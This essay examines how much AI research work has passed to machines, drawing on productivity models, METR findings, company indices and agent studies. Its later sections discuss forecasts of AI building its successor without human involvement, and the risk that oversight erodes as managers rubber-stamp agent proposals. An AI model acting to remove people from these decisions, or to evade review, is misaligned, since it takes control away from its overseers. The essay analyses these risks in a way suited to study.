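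In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and code output rises by a factor M while the rest stays the same, total output rises by

U = M^β

With half the time on code and eight times as much of it, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This model assumes a single value for how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore varied this value, called the elasticity of substitution, which is low if code is of little use without the other work and high if one can replace the other. For each value, he calculated how much AI must have sped up coding to produce eight times as much code.

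| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Gain in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The gain hardly changes, because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers move their time to that work, so producing eight times the code means that coding has become extremely fast and has freed a lot of time. If code can replace other work, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times the code.

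The eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the gain, because a line may be worth less than before. In an early-2025 trial by METR, programmers wrote more lines when they were allowed to use AI, 1.83 times as many by Kwa's rough central estimate. Adjusting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. When Kwa also accounts for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, he gets a gain of 1.84- to 2.08-fold. People may also write code they would previously have skipped. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redid all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. His central estimate of the gain is about 2.5-fold.

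Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up the company's research by less than 2.5 times, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which research speeds up by a factor of roughly (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45. If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires making them about 3.5 times as productive.

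Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up research about 3.9 times, above the top of METR's range. Either the staff overestimate their gains or the formula gives too much weight to people's work. Infobae says METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

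There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. METR later found it impossible to repeat the trial because too many programmers didn't want to work without AI, which suggests that the tools had become much more useful. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

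People may also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain strictly, as one where the company would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The article calls a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. Someone who finishes a script in a twelfth of the time could honestly report a twelvefold gain on that task while their gain across all their work is far less than fourfold.

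### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on what those models classify as leading.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

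The two measures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's is a share of all its work and OpenAI's is the ability to do one kind of task. Neither measures how much faster research has become, and both could reach their maximum while people still chose every project. For example, an agent might lead all the work on making a model's memory more efficient after a manager chose that goal.

### Two studies of research agents

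Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents couldn't have read the answers during training, and the researchers who had written the papers could compare the agents' work with their own. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

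The study covered only two papers, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question differently. Anthropic has also released stronger models since July. Even so, the agents could build and run what a project needed, but they didn't produce research that experts on the question would accept. A count of merged code doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

Anthropic reported a more successful case in August 2026. Its automated alignment researchers, agents that study how to make models behave as intended, mitigated ten failures that people had selected. Choosing which failures to fix is a large part of such research because it requires judging which ones matter and which can be fixed. The result is good evidence that agents can find methods for a stated problem, but it is little evidence of whether they could have chosen the failures themselves.

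### Which parts have passed to machines

Anthropic describes a similar progression in its employees' careers. New staff fix a fault that someone else has described, such as a broken export button. More experienced staff are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude's judgment in choosing goals still has large gaps, in both engineering and research.

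| Part of the work | How far it has passed to machines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very little | OpenAI's staff set its priorities, and people selected the ten alignment failures |
| Proposing methods | Partly, once someone has stated the problem | Agents mitigated the ten failures, but METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions to the main training stages |
| Writing code | Mostly, at Anthropic | Claude writes over 80% of merged code, and engineers direct and review it |
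| Running experiments | Largely, for well-specified experiments | Agents did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues, but OpenAI's staff often step in on longer tasks |
| Judging results | Mostly where a program can check them | The authors of both unpublished papers rejected the agents' results |

The rows overlap in practice. An agent that runs forty experiments has to decide which to run next, and each time it is choosing a small research question. Choosing also depends on judging, since a researcher who can't tell a promising result from a fluke won't know what to follow up. Automated searches that propose and score candidates avoid this difficulty because their evaluator is fixed in advance, so their success is weak evidence about research that has no such evaluator.

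The table mostly describes two companies, which choose which figures to publish. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied models that anyone can use. They found that abilities useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, so some of the table's entries may soon be out of date.

### Forecasts of AI building its successor

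Several people expect the remaining human work to disappear soon. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR's findings led some observers to expect full recursive self-improvement sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

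Such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed curve. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 points in the six months to August 2026. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will reach 51% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. But shares often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds grow by a constant factor in each period. The odds that Claude leads a piece of work rose 35-fold over those six months, from about 1:99 to about 26:74. Another 35-fold increase would bring the share to 92% by February 2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the last tenth of the work may be the hardest to automate.

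Even a score of 100% on this index wouldn't fulfil Clark's forecast, because the index counts work that Claude leads under supervision. I'd also be cautious about inferring from METR's doubling that AI will build its successor without human involvement. Most of the speedup came from people using AI as an assistant, and a very good assistant could make researchers several times faster without taking over their decisions. But the same evidence gives little reason to be confident that people will keep making those decisions. METR sees a significant risk that better models will speed up progress further, and companies will have a reason to hand over to AI any decision that holds up the work.

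### What would show that machines choose the questions

To test whether an agent can choose research projects as well as people can, a company could divide a research budget in two. Researchers would choose the projects in one half and an agent would choose those in the other, both working from the same broad aim, such as making training cheaper. The same agents would carry out all the projects, so that any difference in results came from the choices. After six months, the company would compare how much each half had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the agent's half did as well over several rounds, the choice of projects within that aim would have passed to machines.

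The company would have to run the agent's projects without screening them first. If an agent suggests a thousand questions and researchers pursue the ten best, the researchers have done much of the choosing. Reports that managers approve nearly everything an agent proposes are also hard to interpret, since the managers may have stopped reading the proposals. Someone could test this by slipping in a few plausible proposals that duplicate failed work and seeing whether the managers reject them.

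A person still chose the aim of making training cheaper. A harder test would give the agent a laboratory's whole record, including its abandoned projects, and ask what the laboratory should try to achieve. Nobody could score the answer within six months, because researchers would have to wait to see whether other people took up the questions the agent proposed, as they do with one another's questions.
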